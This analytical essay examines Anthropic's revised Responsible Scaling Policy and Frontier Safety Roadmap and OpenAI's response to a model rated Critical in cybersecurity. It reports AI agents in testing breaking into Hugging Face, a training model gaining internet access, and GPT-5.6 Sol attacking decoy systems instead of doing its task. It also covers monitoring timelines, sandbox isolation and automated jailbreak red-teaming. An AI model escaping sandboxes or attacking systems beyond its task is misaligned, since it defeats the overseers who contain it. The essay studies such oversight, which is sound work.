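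Google DeepMind left itself more discretion by writing in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That sentence specifies no trigger and does not require the company to announce a change.

All three companies have reason to fear losing ground to a rival that spends less on safety, but the clauses also affect how binding researchers' deadlines are. Under OpenAI's rule, another company's release can remove a safety team's deadline. Under Anthropic's, a pause enforces the deadline for a team working on state-proof security only if the company is in one of two rather unlikely positions.

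Anthropic did attach conditions to going ahead for competitive reasons. If it judges the risk from the whole industry to be high and continues partly because its own contribution is small, it must say so in a Risk Report. It must also compare itself with competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument about its small contribution plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report.

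### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months. A revision can strengthen the policy by giving the company more duties, or weaken it by making a threshold harder to reach, so that duties start later.

| Version | Main changes | Effect on Anthropic's duties |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Clarified that the AI research threshold means doubling the pace of AI progress, not researchers' productivity; stated that Anthropic may pause whenever it thinks fit | Lower than under the looser reading; the statement on pausing adds no duty |
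| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and gave it approval over the choice of reviewers | Higher |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Redefined the threshold for novel weapons; changed the rules for updates between Risk Reports | Mixed |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Narrowed the AI research threshold; reduced the number of staff entitled to unredacted reports; required disclosure of redactions; let several reviewers each see part of a report | Mostly lower, but higher on redactions |

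The novel-weapons threshold shows why it can be hard to tell whether a revision raises or lowers a threshold. In February it covered models that could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. Since May the harm need only be comparable to COVID-19, which widens the threshold. But the model must now be able to replace scarce expertise, letting a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes do work, from design to release, that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

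A model that helped such a team a great deal without replacing the specialist might have met the February wording but would not meet the newer one. The new definition describes the danger more precisely, and testers can compare a model with a specialist more easily than they can decide what "significantly help" means. But a model probably has to be more capable to meet the new definition. The threshold for known weapons stayed the same throughout.

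Anthropic had even more trouble with the AI research threshold. It presented the April change as a clarification, made after readers pointed out that the original wording could mean two things. With the July change, Anthropic decided that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI is greatly speeding up research but overall progress is no faster than before.

Suppose effective compute has been growing ninefold a year, and chip shortages would now cut this to threefold without AI tools, which keep it at ninefold. Two years of threefold growth equal one year of ninefold growth, so the tools have doubled the rate of progress compared with what it would have been. But the overall pace hasn't changed, so the threshold isn't crossed. Anthropic reasons that such a trend is more likely to continue than to accelerate, and the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway improvement. This is reasonable,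 but the threshold also determines when the policy requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report, and when the commitments to delay apply. Anthropic could therefore come to depend heavily on AI models to do its research without triggering either, as long as the models could not replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost.

The revisions weakened internal scrutiny in some ways and strengthened it in others. In version 3.0, Anthropic promised unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. In version 3.4, it promises them to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted version to the rest, because it says some information is too sensitive to circulate in a fast-growing company. Version 3.0 also required "separate internal reviewers" to criticise each report, but by version 3.4 Anthropic promised only to seek comprehensive internal feedback. The Trust, however,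 gained real powers in April. None of the four revisions brought back the general commitment to pause.

### The argument over a broken promise

In February, Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. He normally reads such policies closely for their exact wording, but thought this mattered less for version 3.0 because its basic design principle was flexibility. He still expected the policy to have some influence on the company.

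Oliver Habryka, a long-standing critic of the strategy behind these policies, gave the most specific account of what people had been told. He said that when he complained that Anthropic was advancing the state of the art, employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was the firm commitment he should hold the company to. He recalls none of them saying that the commitment depended on rivals doing the same. He did not extend this criticism to Karnofsky, whose public statements he found consistent. Another commenter disagreed and quoted Karnofsky's 2024 paper, which defined if-then commitments as including delaying development if necessary. Karnofsky pointed to the paper's suggestion that companies include escape clauses.

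Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. But he says bringing about a voluntary pause was never a core goal of the idea. He had always expected a new kind of policy to change fundamentally, and he has seen few concrete examples of who promised what to whom.

The written record supports the critics on how an ordinary reader would have understood Anthropic's commitment. The 2023 exception covered only an extreme emergency, and the 2025 version still opened with a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Anthropic then abandoned that commitment before the competitive situation it feared had arisen, so it did not rely on an exception.

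Habryka concluded more broadly that if a company can rewrite a commitment whenever its leaders stop believing in it, what they think at the time decides whether it pauses. An Anthropic employee replied that the old text had been clear about when the company would pause, and that whether the company might change the text was a separate matter. The old text was clear on that point, but this doesn't help anyone predict what the company will do. Karnofsky's reply is that changing the policy was far from easy. He began pushing for it in February 2025, and it took a year.

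### Weaker pressure and the signal to rivals

Karnofsky concedes that missing a Roadmap goal has milder consequences than having to stop training, and says that people inside Anthropic argued about this too. He thinks the old policy got most of its force from everyone knowing that leadership had publicly backed a goal, which made it harder to make decisions that endangered it. Embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews can still provide some of that pressure. He also thinks that people work harder towards a specific and realistic goal.

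Early evidence is mildly encouraging. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists one research goal, on red-teaming, as finished almost three months early. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. The delay shows that Anthropic can still choose to wait, but critics worried about whether it would do so when waiting was very expensive. Six weeks is also much shorter than the years Karnofsky thought the old requirements might take.

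*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, takes a middle position on the change. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than retaining commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It welcomes the Roadmap and the Risk Reports, though they still rely largely on self-reporting. It expresses hope that other companies will copy them, but also concern that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In its view, whether the update does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how its rivals respond.

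Karnofsky thinks the loss is small because he doesn't believe any leading company would pause significantly on its own because of such a policy. If Anthropic had waited until it was about to break the commitment, he argues, rivals would have learned that companies drop these policies as soon as they become inconvenient. He also rejects the idea that one company pausing alone would alert others to the danger. There may be a long period when nobody can show either that models are safe or that they are dangerous, and a company that paused then might look deluded and help its rivals raise money. He adds that a company leading the race is more convincing when it proposes that everyone stop racing than one that has fallen behind.

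He thinks pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, but he is not confident that anyone could define them in advance. This is a serious problem for any if-then commitment, especially at the highest capability levels, where companies know least about what the models will be like.

MalcolmMcLeod, a commenter, objected that Anthropic treats political will as outside its control, although its leaders help shape it. If competition was forcing the company to drop useful safety measures, he wrote, it should be saying so as loudly as possible. Karnofsky agrees that society can't leave the matter to the companies, but one commenter complained that he said so in a single sentence deep in a long essay, and asked what Anthropic was doing about it. Another participant answered that Anthropic does much of this through the new policy, by publishing what the whole industry would need to do and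 inviting outside auditors.

The rewrite was still drawing criticism in the autumn. In a dispute that Mowshowitz reports, Nathan Calvin listed it among his reasons to doubt Anthropic's commitment to safety. Dario Amodei responded with a list of sacrifices the company had made for safety, including strictly filtering biology questions and delaying a model.

### Whether the levels drew people away from other work

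Habryka also objected that plans combining tests of dangerous abilities with company commitments had used up, by his estimate, about 60 percent of the AI safety community's talent and funding. He would have preferred to press governments for direct limits on training. If he is right, the effort spent on levels that went unmet also kept these people from other research and lobbying.

Others in the discussion thought the figure was too high. One pointed out that many researchers had kept working on reducing misalignment, and that METR and Apollo, another testing organisation, had largely moved away from this strategy at least a year earlier. A METR staff member said that only two or three of its current employees had worked full-time in technical safety research before joining. Habryka's side answered that many more had belonged to the same community and would probably have worked on related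 projects. Nobody produced a proper count, so the 60 percent figure remains one informed person's impression.

Karnofsky drew the opposite lesson from the same history. He had seen almost no political support for limiting the size of training runs, and somewhat more for rules based on tests and transparency. He thinks governments' failure to act is a bigger setback for people who wanted an immediate pause than for people who wrote conditional policies.

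### Was the requirement wrong, or was the research late?

Defenders of the rewrite tend to argue that the requirement was a mistake, while critics suspect that Anthropic dropped it because the company was going to miss it. Both can be true. If the requirement was a mistake, Anthropic should have dropped it even if the safeguards had been ready. But if the research was late, the capability level had exposed a gap, as intended, and Anthropic responded by removing the deadline.

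Several of Karnofsky's arguments do not depend on the state of the research. He argues that one company's pause does little for the world if others continue, and that protecting weights from the strongest states may be a worse use of effort than improving security more broadly. He also argues that a rule that attaches such heavy consequences to honest risk assessment will tend to corrupt it. The timing also gives this side some support, since he started pushing for the change three months before Anthropic activated ASL-3, when the higher levels were not yet an immediate problem.

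What Anthropic kept suggests that it stopped committing to the higher requirements because the safeguards were not ready in time. It could meet the ASL-3 requirements at reasonable cost, and it still commits to them regardless of what competitors do. The higher requirements, which it could not meet, are now recommendations. The argument that one company's safeguards achieve little when others have none should also apply to some extent to ASL-3, because an attacker can use a rival's unprotected model. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards because it already had them. The company also lists requirements that are "very hard to meet unilaterally" among its reasons for restructuring the policy.

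Anthropic never told researchers exactly what to build, which weakens the argument that the research was late. Some of it would probably have been late under any specification, since no company can quickly secure itself against the most capable states. But Anthropic dropped its deadline for defining ASL-4 in March 2025, and it is hard to know how far researchers would have got with a clearer target. Under the new policy, Anthropic funds exploratory security projects that look much like the long shots Karnofsky had thought wasteful. It now has to complete these projects, but it no longer has to succeed in stopping the attackers before it trains its next model.

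Anthropic seems to have changed its mind about who should be bound by the requirement, and to have done so at that point because the safeguards were out of reach. It had made a smaller change of the same kind in May 2025, when it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by the ASL-3 security standard days before that standard applied. Anthropic has since written that it will try to avoid weakening Roadmap goals "simply because we are unable to achieve them". Outsiders will find this hard to check, because a company that is about to miss a goal can usually find a good argument against it. They would need to see the argument before the goal was in trouble, but Karnofsky's case against the old levels became public only on the day Anthropic replaced them.

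## Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap and its dated research goals

Anthropic sets a date for each goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, whereas its old policy tied goals to capability levels. Staff have to finish a piece of work by 1 January 2027, for example, regardless of how capable the models are by then.

### How Anthropic sets, changes and grades its goals

Anthropic sets its own goals in security, misuse safeguards, alignment and policy. Each goal has a description of the work and a target date, and some include Anthropic's confidence in meeting that date. All full-time employees can read the full roadmap, but the public version is redacted, partly to avoid helping attackers.

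Anthropic can change a goal at any time, but it logs each change, even the correction of a mistyped date. It also keeps the old wording in its *Previous goals* (2026), so anyone can compare the versions.

Anthropic grades its own progress on the goals. If it misses one, it has to discuss this in its next Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. A miss has no other automatic consequence, such as delaying a release or training run. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks only whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could also commit to minimum staffing or investment for the goals, which would be a relatively easy way to make it more accountable.

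Capability levels still play a small part. Anthropic's policy lists several Roadmap goals as its plan for models that can automate the work of large research teams, and the company expected to finish most of the goals before such models arrived. In February 2026 it thought they could arrive as soon as early 2027, and it gave all but one of its first goals a target date of 1 January 2027 or earlier. The exception, a broad set of security improvements, is due in July 2027. Because the goals have fixed dates instead of deadlines tied to a capability level, the safeguards will be late if the models arrive sooner than Anthropic forecast.

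### The goals so far

The table combines the October 2026 version of the Roadmap, in which Anthropic (2026) reported on most of its goals, with the archive of former goals. Confidence levels come from the archive, so goals that are still open have a dash instead.

| Area | Goal | Target date | Stated confidence | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Choose and begin one to three long-shot projects | 1 April 2026 | High | Done |
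| Security | List the components of a highly secure research environment and estimate costs | 15 May 2026, then 30 September | None | "Broadly achieved", with little work on physical security |
| Security | Prototype a way to tie a model's outputs to its weights | 30 September 2026 | None | Done |
| Security | Make most of a long list of general improvements | 1 July 2027 | – | Open, with two areas added |
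| Safeguards | Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | High | Done, with no follow-up goal |
| Safeguards | Red-team better than the bug bounty | 1 January 2027 | Moderate | Done on 6 October |
| Safeguards | Investigate attacks with little or no human help | 1 January 2027 | – | Open |
| Alignment | Check systematically that Claude follows its Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Moderate, but high for some parts | Retired, partly met |
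| Several areas | Keep central records of AI development and search them with AI | 1 January 2027 | – | Open |
| Policy | Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | None | Done, as recorded on 8 July |
| Policy | Propose how governments can support evaluators embedded in AI companies | 15 December 2026 | – | Open |
| Policy | Propose ways to control the pace of AI development | 15 January 2027 | – | Open |

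In May, Anthropic (2026) had seven goals open. By October it had five, and two of those were new policy proposals.

### Long-shot security research

Anthropic calls its long-shot security research "moonshot R&D". The goal for April 2026 was only to choose one to three projects, start them and set more detailed goals. Each project would then have six months to produce a working answer to its main questions. The candidates included continuous vetting of employees in sensitive jobs and a study of using confidential computing throughout a model's development, an idea RAND's experts had favoured. Anthropic chose another candidate, a mock secure research environment, and added a project that was not on its published list.

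The mock environment imitates, on a very small scale, how Anthropic's staff would work under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few limited remote connections and strong physical protection. Anthropic wanted to learn how much these conditions would reduce productivity. It planned to list the necessary components and estimate costs and timelines by 15 May.

Ten days before that deadline, Anthropic moved it to 30 September to put the resources into general security improvements. It expected the change to make the company safer, and said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. In October it reported that it had run workloads in prototype environments, listed the controls it would need and begun to install them. It had done little on physical security. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, so the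 project seems to have made it less sceptical. Its summary gives no figure for the lost productivity.

The other project aims to detect tampering with a model. An attacker who got into Anthropic's systems might alter a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve the attacker. Anthropic proposed "provable inference", which would sign each output in a way that ties it to one specific set of weights. An ordinary digital signature would not be enough, because it shows only that nobody changed the text after a machine signed it, and a machine running altered weights could sign its outputs too.

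By October Anthropic had a prototype running on its production systems that checked whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. It had also started signing all the text its models exchange internally, which revealed one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic judged that it had fully achieved the goal, but renamed the project "inference verification" because it now thought several methods could give enough assurance. The broader aim may be better engineering, though it is less strict than the proof Anthropic originally described, and the company announced the change while grading itself.

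These projects are far from stopping a leading state, but Anthropic had asked only for prototypes and estimates. Asking for prototypes partly addresses Karnofsky's complaint that the ASL-4 goals were too abstract to work towards, since a team can tell whether it has built one. Anthropic removed both projects from the Roadmap on 19 October without adding another long-shot goal, so the next steps have no public deadline.

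### Automated red-teaming against the bug bounty

In February 2026, Anthropic set out to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that at least matched the combined ability of the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty. It did so because it expects that it may one day face more sophisticated attackers than these participants, including large state-sponsored teams. It would judge success by whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's. It had a technical approach in mind but warned that research progress is hard to predict.

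For the comparison, Anthropic used the bounties it ran against its biological weapons classifiers between 20 April and 11 September. The automated system attacked three generations of classifiers with the same eight questions as the human participants, for a total of 24 contests. It beat the best human submission in 23 of them and tied it in the other. The system needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

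Luck is an unlikely explanation. The 24 contests are not independent, because the same questions recur against related classifiers. But even if only the eight questions count, a system no better than the humans would come out ahead on all of them with a probability of:

(1/2)⁸ = 1/256 ≈ 0.4 percent

Comparing the system with the best of all the human attempts is also a fairly strict test.

It is less clear that the system can replace the bounty. The goal covered chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison tested only biology. The best submission measures how strong an attack is, but a crowd may also find many different weaknesses, and fixing the strongest attack could leave the others open. Scores for single questions don't show whether the system finds universal jailbreaks, which are Anthropic's main concern. A win shows that the system did better than a person, but not how much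 dangerous help either of them got. Anthropic built the system, designed the test and judged the result, and it plans to publish a longer account.

The new system's speed may matter more than how well it does against bounty participants. In 2025 Anthropic could already retrain and check a classifier within about three hours, so finding weaknesses probably took much longer than fixing them. With the new system, Anthropic could attack each classifier thoroughly before deploying it. But a government might be able to build a similar system, and beating bounty participants doesn't show that Anthropic could stay ahead of a government.

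The goal also didn't require Anthropic to fix the problems the system found before releasing a model. The company has other reasons to fix them, because it separately promises to keep its protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

### Goals that Anthropic moved, loosened or dropped

The clearest shortfall is in alignment. Claude's Constitution publicly describes the character and principles Anthropic wants its models to have. It is separate from the rules used to train the classifiers. By 1 October, Anthropic meant to keep the constitution up to date, check its training data against it, and assess each major model's behaviour. It also promised to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, probably by trying its methods on deliberately misaligned models.

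Anthropic had already loosened one goal in July. Originally, Anthropic had 90 days to publish an updated Constitution after an internal update. Under the new wording, the 90 days start when the company deploys a model trained on the new text, which could be months later. Anthropic called this a clarification.

On 19 October, eighteen days after the target date, Anthropic retired the whole goal. It had kept the Constitution public and current and had made the assessments a regular practice, with interpretability evidence in all its recent reports on new models. But it admitted that it had tested its alignment arguments less extensively than it had intended. This testing was one of the most important parts of the goal, because METR had criticised Anthropic in 2025 for relying on model organisms whose misbehaviour was too easy to catch.

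Anthropic also stopped routinely checking its training data against the Constitution, because the checks had found nothing that its other reviews missed. A later check on a sample found nothing either. Stopping is sensible if the checks work, but they covered only problems that Claude could detect, and a check that misses problems would also find nothing. Anthropic could test the checks by planting bad examples in the data and seeing whether they are caught.

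The Roadmap now has no dated goal for alignment. Anthropic says it is still working out which alignment goals are most effective, and promises to keep the published Constitution up to date in the meantime.

Anthropic also decided against a new goal on data retention. It promises many customers that it won't keep records of their use, which makes misuse harder to detect. It finished an internal report on this problem three days early, then began a major project to change its practices for certain future models. It set no public deadline for the project because it thought other internal processes would create enough pressure to finish it.

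### What dates gain and what they lose

Dated goals can cover work that no capability level requires. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, for example, but one of the company's open goals is to build a system that investigates suspected cyberattacks by looking for patterns across many users. The company's planned records of AI development would help against thieves, malicious employees and misaligned models, so they aren't tied to any single danger. GovAI thought that concrete near-term goals made Anthropic's plans easier to assess than the old ASL-4 standards did.

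Dated goals also let a company move people to more useful work. Anthropic delayed the mock environment to work on general security, which Karnofsky feared it had neglected. If a capability level had required the mock environment, the same choice could have delayed a release. But outsiders can't judge this decision until 2027, when the security improvements are due.

The main loss is that no decision depends on the work. Mowshowitz thought the most important gap in the new policy was the lack of any check before release. He also thought the goals Anthropic tied to automated research addressed secondary dangers, such as misuse and theft, and did not prepare the company for very rapid gains in capability. The goal on the pace of development now addresses that danger, but only through proposals to governments. Anthropic can also meet this goal by explaining why it decided not to publish a proposal.

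Because Anthropic grades itself in public, it has reason to choose goals it can reach. It was highly confident of meeting only two of its first goals in full, writing a report and choosing some projects, and it finished both roughly on time. Of the two goals with mostly moderate confidence, it completed one early and partly met the other. Stating its confidence is useful because, over many goals, outsiders could check whether the company succeeds about as often as it expects to, but four results are far too few for that.

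Anthropic hopes other developers will publish their own roadmaps. In March 2026 GovAI counted eleven other companies with safety frameworks, but no other major developer appears to have published a comparable list of dated safety goals, with grades and a record of changes.

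## OpenAI's Critical cyber level and the safeguards built after it was reached

OpenAI still ties its safeguards to capability levels rather than to goals with set dates. In August 2026, it concluded that one of its models might have reached Critical, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had defined that level years earlier but had never decided which safeguards a Critical model would need.

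### What OpenAI had defined and what it had left open

The April 2025 version of the framework, which was in force when the model arrived, defines two cybersecurity levels. Both definitions mention exploits, which are working methods of attack that use a software flaw.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI required |
|---|---|---|
| High | Remove bottlenecks that limit cyberattacks today, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the search for useful flaws and their exploitation | Security controls, misuse safeguards before outside release, and misalignment safeguards before large-scale use inside the company |
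| Critical | Find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards and security standards for this level |

OpenAI worried that one person or group with a Critical model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI itself.

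*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the High definition as vague and points out that a model might help human hackers enormously well before it automated anything. It also says the Critical threshold sounds extremely high, but OpenAI placed a model at that level less than seventeen months later.

The framework contains little else about safeguards at Critical. OpenAI wrote that these safeguards would have to withstand misaligned models and malicious people inside or outside the company. It promised to start work on safeguards once a system seemed likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal finding. It also expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. A rule to halt can stop dangerous work, but it doesn't specify any safeguards for engineers to build beforehand. Anthropic's weapons researchers at least had a test to aim for from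 2023.

### From High to Critical in seven months

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, and says it strengthened its misuse safeguards with each later release. By GPT-5.6, it had added classifiers that run on the model's activations and was using automated red-teaming to search for universal jailbreaks.

OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of evaluations and advice from experts. It rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High.

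On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in its training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this set than GPT-5.6 Sol while producing far less text, and it also found two previously unknown flaws. When experts set it to work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

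The Critical definition refers to "many" hardened critical systems, but the evidence OpenAI published covers only a few. The company may have had more evidence, or it may have decided to treat a model this close to the threshold as having crossed it. Anthropic made a similar choice with Claude Opus 4, but had its safeguards ready when it did so.

### Pauses and stricter isolation

OpenAI was already tightening its research systems when the Astra results came in. In July, agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, though Astra was not involved.

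According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company responded to the incident by immediately pausing frontier models on its research computers wherever they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the other workloads one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

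OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. In RL, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. The company held back its largest planned RL run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

The new security requirements have three parts:

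- Any workload that runs code written by a model, or other untrusted code, needs a stronger sandbox. The same applies to software that a model's output could compromise.
- OpenAI separates risky workloads from the internet so that a single breach does not open a way out, or into other internal networks.
- Staff removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut back standing access rights. OpenAI is also building automated attacks that use its own models to test these boundaries continuously.

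Earlier security work under the frameworks, such as Anthropic's limits on outgoing data, mostly aimed to stop people from stealing a model. These controls also have to stop the model from reaching anything outside.

OpenAI applies its strictest rules to Astra and to all other cyber work. On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused because staff had not moved them to compliant systems. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment workloads, which means the pause had delayed safety research too.

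### Monitoring the runs that nobody had monitored

Before July, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on models its staff used internally and on its largest RL runs, which it considered the riskiest. It did not monitor every training run or other workload in which a model used tools. It now requires monitoring for all RL training and all evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the finding of 7 August, it extended the requirement to every other use of Astra with tools.

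The system resembles Anthropic's second-generation biology classifiers. Detectors check the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute. The investigators examine the model's actions, available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards.

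OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a model's activity. For the most serious alerts, the safety, security and research teams then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under these targets, a model could continue for about an hour after the system first flagged it, which is a long time for a model that can attack computer systems without help.

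OpenAI estimates that monitoring costs roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it monitors, inference being the computation a model uses to produce output. If a fixed stock of computers has to do both jobs, the share left for the original work is:

1 / 1.2 ≈ 83 percent

So a research team would lose about a sixth of its output on those machines, although the loss varies a great deal between workloads. Anthropic greatly reduced the overhead of its biology safeguards by using activations for the first check. OpenAI already does this, so most of its remaining overhead probably comes from the investigators and will depend on how often the detectors pass something to them.

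### Evidence that the model is aligned

OpenAI also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It is applying its main alignment techniques at more stages of RL on its most capable models. This includes better detection of unsafe behaviour when scoring the model's work and training the model to be honest about its actions and limits. The company did not say how much evidence it would need to continue a run.

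OpenAI published some results for Astra. One test combined the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the July incident with decoy targets, to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach the decoys in 56 percent of tests in which OpenAI told it to develop exploits, while Astra never did. In another test, Astra never tried to get around an automated reviewer that had just refused one of its actions.

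These are large improvements, but OpenAI modelled the decoy test on a failure it already knew about. The test shows that Astra does not repeat that failure in a similar setting, and it is much weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

Astra refused 91.5 percent of disallowed requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got past the model's refusals, OpenAI also relies on classifiers and account monitoring. It initially limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later.

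### What the level caused and what the incident caused

OpenAI's own statements make it possible to separate much of this work by cause.

| Work | Cause, going by OpenAI's statements |
|---|---|
| Pause of tool-using models on research computers | The July incident |
| Stronger isolation for research workloads in general | The July incident |
| Monitoring of RL training and evaluations with tools, from GPT-5.6 Sol upwards | Mainly the July incident |
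| Two-week pause in RL training | Both, in the August post; the incident, in the September post |
| Hold on the largest RL run, and evidence of alignment throughout training | Both |
| Pause of Astra work that did not meet the stricter controls | The Critical finding |
| Strictest isolation for Astra, and monitoring of all its tool use | The Critical finding |
| Expanded testing of misuse safeguards before release | The Critical finding |

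The incident led to changes across OpenAI's research on frontier models, while the Critical level led mostly to stricter treatment of Astra. The Critical rule depends on a model's rating, so it gave OpenAI no reason to change how it ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which was only at High.

OpenAI's explanation of the measures has changed. In August it stressed to reporters that they were part of a broader tightening as models improve, and not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. By November it was dating its stronger safeguards from the incident. The later account fits the timing better, since OpenAI had begun restricting its research systems before it had the Astra results. OpenAI also had a reason to prefer the August account, because it makes the changes look like foresight.

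The level still affected Astra's release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra down until the company had the right safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public example of a leading AI company slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

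Some of the misuse work would probably have happened without a capability level. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI sees sales for defensive cybersecurity as a crucial source of revenue, and a company that sells hacking tools to defenders needs a way to keep attackers out. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November OpenAI released the specialised model, which it also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. But commercial interest also favours an early release and few blocked requests. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to get in the way of legitimate users more than it wanted in the long run, and the level explains its decision to accept this better than revenue does.

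### How late the safeguards were

The lead time depends on the safeguard. In the table, it runs from 7 August, when OpenAI began to treat Astra as possibly Critical.

| Safeguard | When it was ready | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of Astra whenever it acts as an agent | 7 August, by OpenAI's account | About zero |
| Conditions for restarting the largest RL run | 28 August | Minus 3 weeks |
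| Safeguards that OpenAI judged sufficient for release | 1 September | Minus 3½ weeks |
| A Critical standard written into the framework | Apparently not by 9 November | At least minus 13 weeks |

Anthropic's research paper on its biology classifiers came about four months before the model that needed them. OpenAI's safeguards for Critical cyber capability came roughly three to four weeks after tests showed that Astra had reached that level. Even this understates how late they were, because the incident had given OpenAI a head start on isolation and monitoring, which it would otherwise have had to begin in August. Astra may also have reached the level some time before the tests showed it.

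OpenAI had some warning, because it had rated a model High in February and Critical was the next level. It had promised to start work on safeguards when a model looked likely to reach that level, and it improved its misuse safeguards over those months. It had also expected to update the framework before it needed a Critical standard, but there is no sign that it wrote one during that time.

It is debatable whether OpenAI followed its own rule. The framework called for a halt to further development until the company had specified safeguards for Critical. OpenAI paused the Astra work that fell short of its new controls and continued the rest. It could argue that work meeting the controls was allowed to continue once it had specified them on 7 August, or that the halt did not strictly apply until it confirmed the rating in September. A stricter reading is that the framework required more than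 a list of measures in a blog post. OpenAI also announced on a single day that Astra was Critical, what safeguards a Critical model needed, and that Astra had them, so nobody outside the company could judge the requirement before OpenAI declared it met.

### Safety cases for training

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more formal check on training, under which companies would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI treats that as an aspiration because each new level of capability can bring surprises.

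The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists the main technical recommendations:

- Clean the training data, and score models so that they gain nothing from exploiting loopholes in a task.
- Measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set limits beyond which a run may not proceed.
- Keep a model's written reasoning hidden from the automated graders that score it.
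- Attack the sandboxes and the systems around them repeatedly, using versions of the models in training.
- Store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter.
- Monitor runs live, and pause them automatically if a serious alert comes in.

Hiding the reasoning from graders avoids the training pressure that METR had asked Anthropic about in 2025. Under the limits on test recognition, a run could stop because of how the model tends to behave, whereas every threshold in the 2025 framework concerned what a model could do.

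IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that OpenAI also proposed rules for managers. Several senior people, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of training would be responsible for the safety case and incident response, and this would count in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. These rules look like the forcing function Amodei described in 2023, because they give people who want the run to go ahead a personal reason to get the safety work done.

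The guidelines cover only RL training, not use inside or outside the company. They are OpenAI's recommendations, and it expected them to change.

A second incident occurred on 20 September, about a month after OpenAI had announced stricter isolation, when a model in training gained limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In October, it said that training had resumed and that its most advanced models would now train without internet access, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. A total ban is easier to check than a set of permitted connections, but it also suggests that OpenAI no longer trusted the safeguards it had described in August to make those connections safe.

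### Safeguards by stage

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, groups the new measures by stage of a model's life. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

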